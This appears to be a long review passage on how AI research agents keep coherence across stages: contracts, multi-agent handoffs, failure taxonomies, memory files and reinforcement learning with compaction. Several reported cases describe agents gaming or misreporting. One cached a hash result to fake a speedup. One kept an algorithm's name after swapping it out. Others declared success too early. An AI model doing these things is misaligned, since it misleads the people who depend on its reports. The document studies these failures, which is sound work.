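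This agrees with their argument but is a weak test of the program, because the program was given the rule to apply to each pair, while the judges had to look for any fault. The judges also never called a faulty package sound. When they did not flag one, they either said they lacked the information or returned no answer. Waks and Glocker have not yet tested whether contracts make working agents deviate less, and much of the system for handling permitted changes exists only as a specification.

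The approach works only if the agent can't rewrite the contract or the record of its runs. Even with both protected, a digest shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters scientifically. A different batch size may be a harmless adjustment to fit the hardware, or it may alter how the network trains, so the contract has to state which settings the agent may change. A contract also can't enforce a decision that nobody wrote down. If it requires removing near-duplicates but gives no threshold, the agent can choose one after seeing the results without breaking the contract.

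## Handoffs between agents

Compaction is in effect a handoff from an agent to itself. When work passes to a different agent, the receiver also starts without the sender's history and has only the message and files the sender leaves.

### What each agent can see

Systems with several agents mostly use one of three arrangements, or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | What an agent can see | What it can't see |
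|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline, with one agent per stage | The previous agent's output, and any earlier files it opens | Why the previous agent made its choices, and what it tried and dropped |
| Lead agent with helpers | The lead sees the whole task and the helpers' reports; a helper sees its own assignment | The lead can't see most of a helper's work; helpers can't see each other |
| Peers sharing a workspace | The common files and messages | The other agents' context windows, and changes to a file since it last read it |

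A single agent keeps everything in one history until its context window fills, but agents in a team have to compress the information they hold into messages for each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the resulting overhead a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025).

### Two histories behind one message

In the duplicate-image project, suppose the data agent gives the coding agent a folder of training images and a note that reads "data ready". The folder may contain the full training set, in which case the coding agent still has to remove the near-duplicates for the cleaned condition. Or the data agent may have already removed them, in which case the coding agent should use the images as they are.

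If the coding agent trains on the folder immediately and the images are still the full set, its "cleaned" runs include every duplicate. If it runs the removal itself first and the data agent has already done so, the second pass finds no duplicates and records zero removals in every class. The random control has to match those counts, so it also removes nothing and ends up identical to the cleaned condition. Each response to "data ready" is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, however well the agent codes.

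Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves the general condition. Let x be a possible state of the project, Ω(x) what the agent observes in that state, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid there. A fixed rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation y,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x with Ω(x) = y

A rule that is always right exists exactly when all the states that look the same to the agent share at least one valid action. If a rule is always right, the action it gives for an observation y must be valid in every state that produces y, so those states share that action. Conversely, if the states behind each observation share a valid action, choosing one such action for each observation gives a rule that is always right. For example, without the random control, "data ready" would be an adequate note, because repeating the removal would be safe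 in both histories.

Guessing helps only a little. Suppose k states look the same to an agent and no two of them share a valid action. An agent that picks at random uses the same probabilities in every state, so its chances of success across the k states add up to at most 1, and in at least one state its chance is no higher than 1/k. The folder has two possible histories, so here that limit is 1/2. Agents who have all seen only the note can't raise the limit by discussing it, but they can by looking in the folder, because a cleaned set has fewer images than the full one.

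Heng tested this with 40 pairs of tasks. Each task gives the agent a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and reapply changes to a shared setting, and the agent must name the current version. One task in each pair hides the last event, so the same log fits three histories with different answers. GPT-6-Sol solved all 40 tasks with the event visible. With it hidden, the model solved between 12 and 17, depending on how much reasoning it did. Splitting the work between a planner and a verifier and taking a majority vote over five attempts each scored 13. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

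The theorem guarantees that no method can reliably beat one in three on the hidden-event tasks, so the low scores were expected. The models' guesses are more informative. GPT-6-Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to about 0.4, so it at least detected that information was missing. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved at most 6, far below the 27 expected by chance, because it nearly always answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing. An agent that receives "data ready" could similarly proceed as if the data agent had followed the plan.

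Some bad handoffs are avoidable despite the theorem. Nobody in the hidden-event tasks knew the answer, but the data agent knows whether it removed the duplicates. Heng therefore treats a failure as one of protocol when the team as a whole has the information. A better sender would have foreseen that the coding agent needed to know about the duplicates, which takes much the same skill as deciding what to keep in a summary.

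### Constraints that belong to no one

Agents can also pass on everything they know and still produce work that is inconsistent as a whole. Heng ran teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for agent teams, with a shared limit of 20 command calls. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, with 57 to 72 calls. Showing them the running total lowered the median from 70 calls to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. Teams stayed within the limit when the harness refused the 21st call, or gave the executor 14 calls and the verifier 6. A single agent with a matching limit never went over. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference between showing the total and enforcing the limit is large.

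Another of Heng's experiments isolates the effect of dividing information among agents. The model had to choose among proposed matches between the terms of several vocabularies. Each of the 40 tasks contained a conflict that appears only when the matches are combined, such as a chain of "same as" links that makes two distinct terms equal. A single agent that saw everything left no conflicts. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, conflicts remained in 9 tasks, and rechecking each pair found none of them. The average quality of the matches was nearly the same (0.796 out of 1 for the separate agents and 0.803 for the single one), so the conflicts came from dividing the task. Checking all the matches together removed all nine conflicts, but the repairs also discarded some correct matches and lowered quality to 0.774.

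Checking each handoff is enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, a result that Heng takes from database theory. A chain from data preparation to coding to analysis is a tree if each agent shares information only with the next. In the duplicate project, the analysis also needs the removal log from data preparation. If the log bypasses the coding agent, the three agents form a loop, and every pairwise check can pass while the whole is inconsistent. Passing the log through the coding agent removes the loop, so that checking each handoff is enough.

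### What taxonomies of team failures show

Cemri and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known list of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). For an early version, expert annotators examined five agent frameworks on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The dataset later grew to 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which divide software projects among agents with job titles. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled these runs. The shares below are quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and come from an analysis of just over 200 runs.

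| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
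| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking incorrectly |

Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early, so these shares do not show how many failures came from using several agents.

Even the misalignment category contains few clear cases of one agent not knowing what another knew. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 runs with that label and found 39 cases in which an agent had acted without taking account of what another agent knew or intended, and in which the record showed a better action. In one, a supervisor agent sent account passwords to an agent that needed an access token. They had already excluded 258 runs on maths problems because the supposed partner only executed code. Each case also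 had to yield a clear question and answer, so 39 is probably an undercount. It still suggests that the 36.9% overstates how often knowledge is lost between agents.

Two taxonomies from October 2026 cover situations that MAST mostly leaves out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) draws on more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files, worked for a different person or organization, and could reach the others only by message. It identifies 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and following instructions.

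Agents with a directory of colleagues often contacted nobody unless the task named the missing documents. Lead agents submitted work before replies arrived. One legal report listed an expert's testimony as "not provided" although an agent the lead had never contacted had it. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although some repeated a calculation. If research agents behave the same way, the coding agent will not look in the folder to find out what "data ready" means. However, research agents usually share a folder and a goal, which makes checking much easier than in these scenarios.

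Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 debates in which a group of agents reached a wrong answer. In 94.9% of them, the group failed to recover from an error, but this is almost true by definition, since a group that recovered would have got the answer right. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both failed and successful debates, while a wrong framing of the problem persisted through the debate in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes.

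Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. When the agents could look up documents, their failure rate on two sets of factual questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. These results fit Heng's argument that new observations can help where more discussion of the same information can't. However, the questions were short, and the agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small.

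### Six agents and four research projects

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline built for machine learning research. Six agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised the project and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Every agent received a listing of the project's shared folder and could open any file in it.

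Three of the four projects failed. One, on coordination between agents trained by reinforcement learning, failed at the coding stage. The other two, on world models (networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions), failed when Trehan and Chopra's system evaluated the results. The successful project found that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) works less well on more strongly aligned models. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions.

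Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failure modes: falling back on defaults from training data, drifting from the planned implementation, losing track of context, declaring success too readily, lacking domain knowledge, and poor judgement in designing experiments. Several of these appeared where one stage met the next:

| Boundary | What the folder contained | What the next agent did |
|---|---|---|
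| Planning to coding | Training settings and instructions on which libraries to use | Made up its own settings and went back to outdated libraries |
| Coding to evaluation | Raw logs of the experiments | Relied on the coding agent's own reports and accepted failed results |
| Evaluation to writing | The original idea and hypotheses | Used only recent files, so the paper read like a list of experiments |

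In one project, the coding agent reported that its new method matched the baseline, but the baseline was scoring less than a tenth of its published result. The evaluation agent did catch a different problem, an algorithm whose name no longer described it. The plan for one of the world models required a planner that searches through possible futures, but training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler, standard method and kept the original name.

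Heng's theorem explains little of this, because the information the agents missed was in the folder. They either didn't open the right file or read an instruction and then overrode it. Much of the drift also happened within a single stage, coding. Trehan and Chopra stopped most of the failed experiments themselves, did not vary the design systematically, and did not test one agent working alone on the same projects for comparison. Four attempts with models from 2025 show that these failures happen, but not that dividing the work caused them.

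### One agent or several on the same budget

A team of agents often uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Kim and colleagues did this across six benchmarks and models from three companies, and also kept the prompts and tools the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers the system combines at the end, a lead agent with helpers, peers who exchange messages, and a combination of the last two.

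The results depended heavily on the task. A lead agent with helpers did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. A team of peers did 9.2% better on web browsing. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning in a game, where each step limits the next. These changes are relative, so a 70% fall would take a success rate of 50% down to 15%.

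Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance. As models improve, single agents will pass it on more tasks, although harder tasks may replace those. Having a lead agent check the work seemed to limit the damage from mistakes. On their measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a lead agent with helpers.

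Giving a team and a single agent the same total budget is a fair test of whether dividing the work is efficient, but it leaves each team member with less. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the losses to this. A team may still be worth having if a single agent cannot make good use of a larger budget. *WybeCoder* (2026), which writes programs together with machine-checked proofs of their correctness, illustrates this possibility. With sequential agents, after about 22 model calls it was better to use extra computation on a new attempt than to continue the same one. When the system split each proof into subgoals for different agents, continuing was better until about 1,200 calls. These handoffs had an unusual advantage, since a formal subgoal specifies exactly what the receiver must prove and software can check the result.

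On ordinary work, the benefit of using a team may come mostly from giving the agents information they would otherwise lack. Heng reanalysed published TeamBench runs and found that full teams passed 13.4 percentage points more often than a single agent that had not seen the full specification. Teams passed 36.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a single agent that had seen it, a difference that could be due to chance. The budgets in those runs were not equal.

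None of these comparisons covers a whole machine learning project. Reading the literature resembles the tasks on which teams did well, but getting from a dataset to a conclusion is more like the planning game, because each stage limits what later stages can validly do.

### A single history or parallel helpers

Software companies had already disagreed about this in practice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for keeping one continuous history. In his example, a lead agent asks one helper to build the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another to build the bird. Even if both helpers have read the original request, their parts may clash in style because neither could see the other's choices. Yan concluded that agents should share their full histories instead of selected messages, and that designers should by default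 rule out any system in which they don't.

The same thing could happen in the duplicate project if one helper wrote the training script for the cleaned condition and another wrote the one for the control. If only one of them decided to flip images at random during training, the comparison would measure the effect of flipping as well as cleaning, even though neither helper had broken an instruction.

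Anthropic argued for parallel helpers in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). "Research" here means answering questions from many sources. A lead agent sends out helpers that search at the same time, each with its own context window, so the system can read far more than one window holds. It also uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so an improvement could come as much from the extra computation as from the division of labour.

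The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. According to Plushcap's summary of a comparison by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Two helpers can read different papers without interfering with each other, but if they edit the same program, they can easily make incompatible choices. Yan's proposal also has a drawback, since a long project still needs compaction, which he admits is hard to get right.

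Later evidence mostly supports splitting reading among several agents while keeping writing with one. Kim and colleagues found that using multiple agents improved performance on web browsing but reduced it on sequential planning. Cognition has since reported that it uses several agents but lets only one make changes at a time, and that systems with many agents writing in parallel are still not widely used. This is a company's account of its own products, without a controlled comparison.

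In the duplicate project, the fifteen training runs would suit parallel helpers, because the configuration files already fix every choice that could affect the comparison. Writing the training script and the image lists would not suit them, because it involves dozens of small decisions that the plan doesn't mention and that have to be the same in all three conditions.

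## Notebooks, progress files and experiment trackers as memory

An agent that relies on files to carry a project between sessions usually needs several, because the parts of the research state change in different ways. For example, a plan gets revised, but the accuracy of a finished run stays the same.

### What each record holds

| Record | What it holds | How it changes | In the duplicate-image project |
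|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and task list | Goal, decisions in force, remaining work | The agent revises it and keeps old versions | Three conditions, five seeds, the hash threshold, runs still to do |
| Notebook | What the agent did, in order, and why | The agent only adds entries | Why the agent distrusts one of the cleaned runs |
| Run tracker | Settings, code version, status and measurements of each run | Software fills it in during the run | Seed, image list, step count and accuracy for all fifteen runs |
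| Version history | Earlier states of the code and text files | Grows with each commit, or saved version | The training script as it was before a repair |
| Statement of current belief | What the results support so far, and how firmly | The agent rewrites it as results arrive | Some classes lost more images than others; no conclusion yet on accuracy |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, built similar distinctions into AiScientist, a team of agents that reproduces papers and enters machine learning competitions. Each file in its shared workspace has a stated purpose, a designated writer and a list of readers. Agents can add entries to the implementation and experiment logs but can't change existing ones. They can revise plans and analyses, but the earlier versions remain available. Each agent starts from a short index of the workspace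 and opens only the files it needs.

An agent benefits from keeping a summary of its current beliefs separate from its notebook. Guesses that turned out to be wrong stay in the notebook permanently, and an agent that reads only the notebook may take one up again. The agent still needs the notebook, because it can't check where a belief came from using the summary alone.

### An entry for one run

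The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* logged about a hundred experiments over ten weeks, using a template with seven fields: a title naming the one thing changed, the motivation, the basis in the literature, the exact change, the budget, the result and the status. The researchers report that the agent's decisions got worse when they briefly dropped the template to save tokens, but they give no figures.

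In the duplicate-image project, an entry for one run of the random control might look like this:

| When written | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Run | Random control, seed 4, second attempt |
| Before launch | Inputs | Plan version 3; code commit 8f2c; image list for control 4 |
| Before launch | Change from plan | Batches of 64 images instead of 128, because the first attempt ran out of memory |
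| Before launch | Expected output | 35,000 training steps; a result file named after this attempt |
| After the run | Job status | Finished; the log shows all 35,000 steps |
| After the run | Result | Validation accuracy 94.1%, copied from the result file |
| After the run | Use of the result | Leave out of the average, because this model saw half as many images as the others |
| After the run | Next step | Rerun with batches of 128 on a GPU with more memory |

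The entry records separately whether the job finished and whether its result is usable. If the agent had written only "control 4 done, 94.1%", the analysis would have included a run that isn't comparable with the others.

A missing field can also make a correct number hard to interpret. In the architecture study's published table, a change to the network's depth and width reached 84.11% on CIFAR-100, 2.77 points above the baseline. The table lists this change as discarded, although the best design from that phase reached only 83.37% after 100 epochs. The 84.11% may come from a longer run, but readers can't tell because the table has no column for training length.

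### One session from start to finish

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) is an early published procedure for work that spans many sessions. It addresses coding agents' tendency to try to build everything at once and to declare the work finished too early. An initializer agent runs once and turns a request, such as one for a copy of the messaging app Slack, into a feature list, a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script. The feature list marks whether each feature passes its tests. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

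In every later session, a coding agent reads the progress file and the version history, builds and tests one feature, commits the code and updates the progress file. A research session can follow much the same steps. Suppose a session in the duplicate-image project starts with the progress note "all fifteen runs complete".

1. The agent reads the plan, the statement of current belief and the latest notebook entries.
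2. It checks them against the files. The tracker shows three runs still in the queue, and three of the fifteen result files are left over from the early trial. The agent corrects the note before doing anything else.
3. It chooses one piece of work. The analysis has to wait for the queued runs, so the agent decides to rerun control 4.
4. It writes the first half of the entry and submits the job. In the architecture study, the agent ended its turn at this point, and a small program prompted it again when the job finished.
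5. It copies the result from the output file, completes the entry and decides whether the result is usable.
6. It moves the trial files out of the results folder, commits the code, updates the plan and the statement of belief, and writes down the next step.

Records are harder to check in research than in software. A coding agent can rerun a feature's test in seconds, but repeating a training run may take hours. In most sessions, a research agent can confirm only that a number came from the run named beside it, not that repeating the run would reproduce it.

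### What replaced the progress file

Anthropic has since simplified the part of its harness that carried work between sessions. A later design (InfoQ, April 2026) uses three agents that communicate through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests and grades it. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing before each chunk of work on what would count as finished, and one such agreement had 27 criteria.

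With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped clearing the context between sessions and ran the build as one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into chunks. It kept the planner because the generator built less without one. It also kept the evaluator, which still caught features that only looked finished, such as a record button that didn't capture sound. These newer models could apparently keep a long build coherent with less help, but they still benefited from a written specification and a separate check.

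The evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, and the first version of the harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. Osmani reports in *Long-running Agents* that Anthropic then moved to a design that separates the model's reasoning, the tools it acts through and the record of the session.

### Taking the shared files away

Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist, running on the model GLM-5, without its shared workspace of files. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, the score fell from 33.7 to 27.3. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 competitions, the share of runs that won medals fell from 81.8% to 50.0%. The system still produced valid submissions and won about as many bronze medals, but fewer silver and gold ones. They conclude that the files matter more for improving a first version than for getting it to run.

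The size of the drop depends partly on AiScientist's design. Its specialist agents do not keep their history between calls, so without the files they have little information about earlier work. An agent that keeps its own history might lose less. Codex with GPT-5.5 won medals in 68.2% of its runs without this workspace, a higher rate than AiScientist's without it, but the comparison is rough because the models differ.

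The competitions also reward a narrower use of memory than a whole research project does. In one of them, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments over 23 hours and raised a validation score from 0.903 to 0.982. A log of failed attempts clearly helps with that kind of search, because the agent can avoid repeating them. Carrying a removal log from data preparation to analysis is a different task, and PaperBench is probably closer to it. But the PaperBench result is less certain, because each full evaluation cost about $832 to grade, which limited how often the researchers could repeat it.

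*FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a system that researches a question on the web and writes a report, and tests how much the structure of the system's notes matters. Removing the control files and replacing the structured workspace with a flat note lowered the report score from 52.8 to 48.7. Readability and instruction-following changed little, so most of the loss was in depth and coverage. The agents still had notes, which suggests that organization matters as well as storage. However, the score fell further, to 42.4, when a single agent did both the research and the writing.

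### How much agents gain from experience

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested whether agents use what they have learned during a project. They ran seven models on tasks such as speeding up a sorting program or training a small model, each scored from 0 to 1. Near the middle of a run, they gave a copy of the agent's current solution to a fresh agent with no conversation history, notes or code comments. On 32 tasks, they then compared the next version that each agent committed.

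Six of the seven models did better with their experience. The gain was largest for LongCat-2.0, at 0.145, and only 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. In one sorting task, GPT-5.5's experience already showed that a certain method was slow, but the fresh agent went straight back to it.

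This experiment doesn't show how much the files contributed, because it erased the conversation and the notes together. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the code, which the fresh agent had to read for the first time.

Li and colleagues also tested written records on their own. Each model finished a task, wrote a short file of lessons from it and then used that file while attempting other tasks of the same kind. Over 19 new tasks, the average score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.063 for GPT-5.5, but fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes. It scored zero in 13 of its 57 runs without the lessons and in none of its runs with them. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues used the same earlier runs both to exclude tasks that any model had nearly mastered and as the baseline.

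They also gave three of the models the entire folder from the earlier task instead of the lessons. The agents could see the list of files and open any of them. The average gain was 0.035 with the lessons and −0.007 with the folder. Both conditions used the same baseline, so selection from the baseline can't explain this difference. A short account of what mattered was therefore more useful than access to all the information. Similarly, GPT-5.3-Codex got no visible benefit from a file of its full history after compaction.

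### Short syntheses and shared world models

The architecture study reached a similar conclusion from experience. Its agent had to read the whole log at the start of each session, but the log eventually grew too long for it to use well. The researchers then had the agent write a short document of "empirical laws", regenerate it periodically and read it along with the log. They report that the agent's later proposals became more coherent. However, they introduced the document at about the same time as the rule to read the full log, and they did only one run with no comparison, so the document may not explain all of the improvement.

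*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a system for analysing scientific datasets, relies even more on a shared synthesis of its findings. Its developers call this structured record a world model, a term also used for predictive networks. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of their outputs to the world model, and consults it to choose the next tasks. An average Kosmos run includes about 200 separate agent runs.

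Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature were accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted results. The percentages imply 11 correct statements out of 19 in the last group, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. If the gap is real, Kosmos is better at producing individual findings than at combining them. Its developers blame a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, which would be more a failure of judgement than of memory.

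Collaborating scientists reported more valuable findings from longer Kosmos runs, up to 20 cycles. In one 35-cycle run, however, the researchers found that the discoveries reported after cycle 8 formed a more cohesive account than the final ones. Mitchener and colleagues credit the world model with keeping long runs coherent, but they don't report results for a version without it, so its contribution is unknown.

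### How records mislead

A correct entry can become misleading when the project changes. In the architecture study, the agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.46 points by turning off drop path, a technique that randomly skips layers during training. It kept that setting for a larger network on CIFAR-100, where turning drop path off lowered accuracy by 0.60 points. The agent started retesting old settings only after the researchers told it to. They suggest recording the dataset and model size with every finding and retesting the most important findings when either changes.

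Memory can also lead an agent to keep acting on an early mistake. On a cryptography task in *Beyond Final Scores*, DeepSeek tried the better algorithm once, found it slow and gave it up. The agent that kept this memory stayed with a weaker method, while an agent without it tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the first agent.

Mistakes that raise the score are harder to notice. Gemini recorded "semantic mocking" as a useful lesson from one task. On another, which was to speed up the SHA-256 hash function, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the function was no faster. If an agent carries that lesson into the next project, the high score will make it look well supported.

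Agents may also fail to use a record that is correct and easy to find. Li and colleagues told every agent to commit its work after each round and keep a journal, so each agent could always recover its best version. Yet DeepSeek's final submissions kept only about 80% of the best score it had reached. *ScienceFlow* (2026) requires the agent to choose, at certain points, whether to continue from its current workspace, change direction or restore an earlier workspace.

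Finally, an agent can record an intention in a way that later reads like a completed action. In the architecture study, the agent repeatedly called in its log for a pivot "to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was another small change to the same design. An agent skimming the log in a new session might conclude that the alternative had already been tried. One safeguard is to have software record each experiment's status. The researchers did this for submitted jobs, using a small program that could return only "queued", "running" or "finished".

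### What a gain from files would mean

If an agent completes more projects when it has files, the harness may be providing the integration instead of the model. This is most plausible for a run tracker, which software can fill in without any judgement from the model. A notebook or a statement of belief is more like a compaction summary, which helps only if the agent records the right things and later uses them. A gain from those files may therefore depend on the agent's own skill at integration, which the files are supposed to replace.

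Li and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. They gave GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 each other's lesson files and measured the average change in score compared with having no lessons.

| Model doing the new tasks | With its own lessons | With the other model's lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | −0.012 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.049 |

GLM improved when it used its own lessons but not when it used LongCat's, and LongCat did not improve with either set. This suggests that both the quality of the lessons and the model's ability to use them matter, and perhaps also how well the lessons suit the model. But the differences are small, they come from only two models, and the lessons were for new tasks rather than the next stage of the same project.

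A better test would stop a research project halfway and have several models write records from the same history. Each model would then continue the project from each set of records, including one set that software generated from the run tracker and version history alone. *CompAct-Bench* did part of this by giving summaries from twelve models to the same agent. If the automatic records worked as well as the best model-written ones, a harness could supply most of what the project needs. If they didn't, and some models consistently wrote more useful records than others that scored equally on the separate stages, that would be evidence for an integration skill in the model itself.

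## Whether reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches coherence across stages

Training may make a model better at keeping project records and acting on them. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If each task is a whole project, the model might learn to carry decisions from stage to stage because its projects fail when it doesn't.

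### One score for the whole run

In end-to-end reinforcement learning, the score arrives only when the whole task is over. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained an agent this way to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The agent makes several attempts at each question, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

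Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average of rⱼ over the other attempts)

If two attempts score 0.80 and 0.30, their advantages are +0.50 and −0.50. Every choice in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the mistakes in a good attempt and discourages the sound decisions in a bad one.

Credit assignment, which means working out which choices helped a run succeed, gets harder as runs get longer. Suppose that saving the removal log in the duplicate-image project raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, so that most runs that save it still fail. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 150 runs with the log and 150 without it, and those runs would also differ in hundreds of other choices. If every attempt at a task fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a 5% success rate, this happens in 66% of groups of eight.

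When Tai and colleagues allowed long attempts from the start, reward rose very slowly, because a weak agent spent most of its extra turns on searches that had already gone wrong. They therefore began with short attempts and raised the limit in steps to 75 turns of tool use. In one run with a limit of 75 from the start, the agent at first did no better than with a limit of 25, and later got worse.

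Training on separate stages avoids much of this difficulty. A grader can score the image lists as soon as the agent makes them, so few choices could have affected the score. But if the grader checks only the lists, the agent gets the same score whether or not it saves the removal log. Rewarding the whole project can encourage the agent to save the log, because the analysis needs it. That reward also goes up when the agent writes better code, so a higher success rate after training isn't enough to tell what the model learned.

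### Training a model to write its own summaries

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied a final reward to runs that outgrow the context window. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the model summarizes its history but keeps its two most recent actions and their results word for word. It can do this up to three times, which divides the run into alternating segments of work and summary.

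The training tasks are software problems. When a run ends, the grader checks whether the solution is correct, and every segment, including the summaries, receives that result as its reward. Li and colleagues give no separate reward for a good summary, because a hand-designed measure may miss details the agent later needs.

To divide the credit within a run, they train a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from the context at each point. A step that raises the prediction gets more credit than one that lowers it. They also multiply the credit in each segment by

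(γλ)ᴺ

where γλ is a number slightly below 1 and N is the number of tokens that the model writes in later segments. If γλ is 0.99999 and the model writes another 50,000 tokens after a summary, the factor is 0.61. Without it, training would treat the final result as if it came immediately after every segment. Removing the factor lowered success on software repairs from 66.4% to 63.0%. But the factor depends only on distance, so it can't single out an early decision that mattered a great deal. That still takes a good critic and many runs.

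Li and colleagues tested their two models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing real software, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks take place in a command-line terminal. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction on in every row.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.8 | 21.3 |
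| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, but summaries left out of the training | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Training the summaries themselves added 1.9 points on repairs, or about four tasks, and 4.5 points on terminal tasks. With the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it added 1.5 points on repairs and 7.8 on terminal tasks.

### Better summaries or better coding

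Better summaries alone can raise an agent's success rate. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate on repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on the summarizer, which is consistent with the differences between summarizers in *CompAct-Bench*.

Training may have improved the summaries, but this is less certain. Claude Opus 5 rated summaries from 79 of the repair tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. CompactionRL averaged 3.52 and the model trained without compaction averaged 3.30 (95% interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.42). The largest improvement was in preserving the task's requirements, which rose from 3.67 to 4.00. The record of failed attempts and the summary's usefulness for continuing each improved by only 0.10. Each model summarized its own runs, so part of the difference could come from tidier work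 that is easier to summarize. On tasks where both models needed compaction, CompactionRL solved 38.1% and the other model solved 28.6%, which may be as few as 8 and 6 tasks out of 21.

A more informative check is to remove compaction. If training mainly improved coding, the gain should remain when the whole run fits in the context window.

| How GLM-4.5-Air works | Repairs, before and after training | Terminal tasks, before and after training |
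|---|---|---|
| 80,000-token window with compaction | 59.8 → 66.4 | 21.3 → 26.2 |
| 160,000-token window without compaction | 59.5 → 61.8 | 20.6 → 24.2 |

Without compaction, the gain on repairs falls from 6.6 points to 2.3, so about two thirds of it seems to depend on working from summaries. The gain on terminal tasks falls only from 4.9 to 3.6, so it looks more like a general improvement. These proportions are rough, because most of the scores vary by one or two points between evaluations. The model also trained in windows of 80,000 tokens, and its lack of practice with longer ones may hide some of its progress in coding.

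### Rewards for managing the context

A final reward alone can even make an agent manage its context worse. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two extra actions: "branch", which starts a separate subtask, and "return", which ends it. The harness then removes the subtask from the context, leaving only a short message about the outcome.

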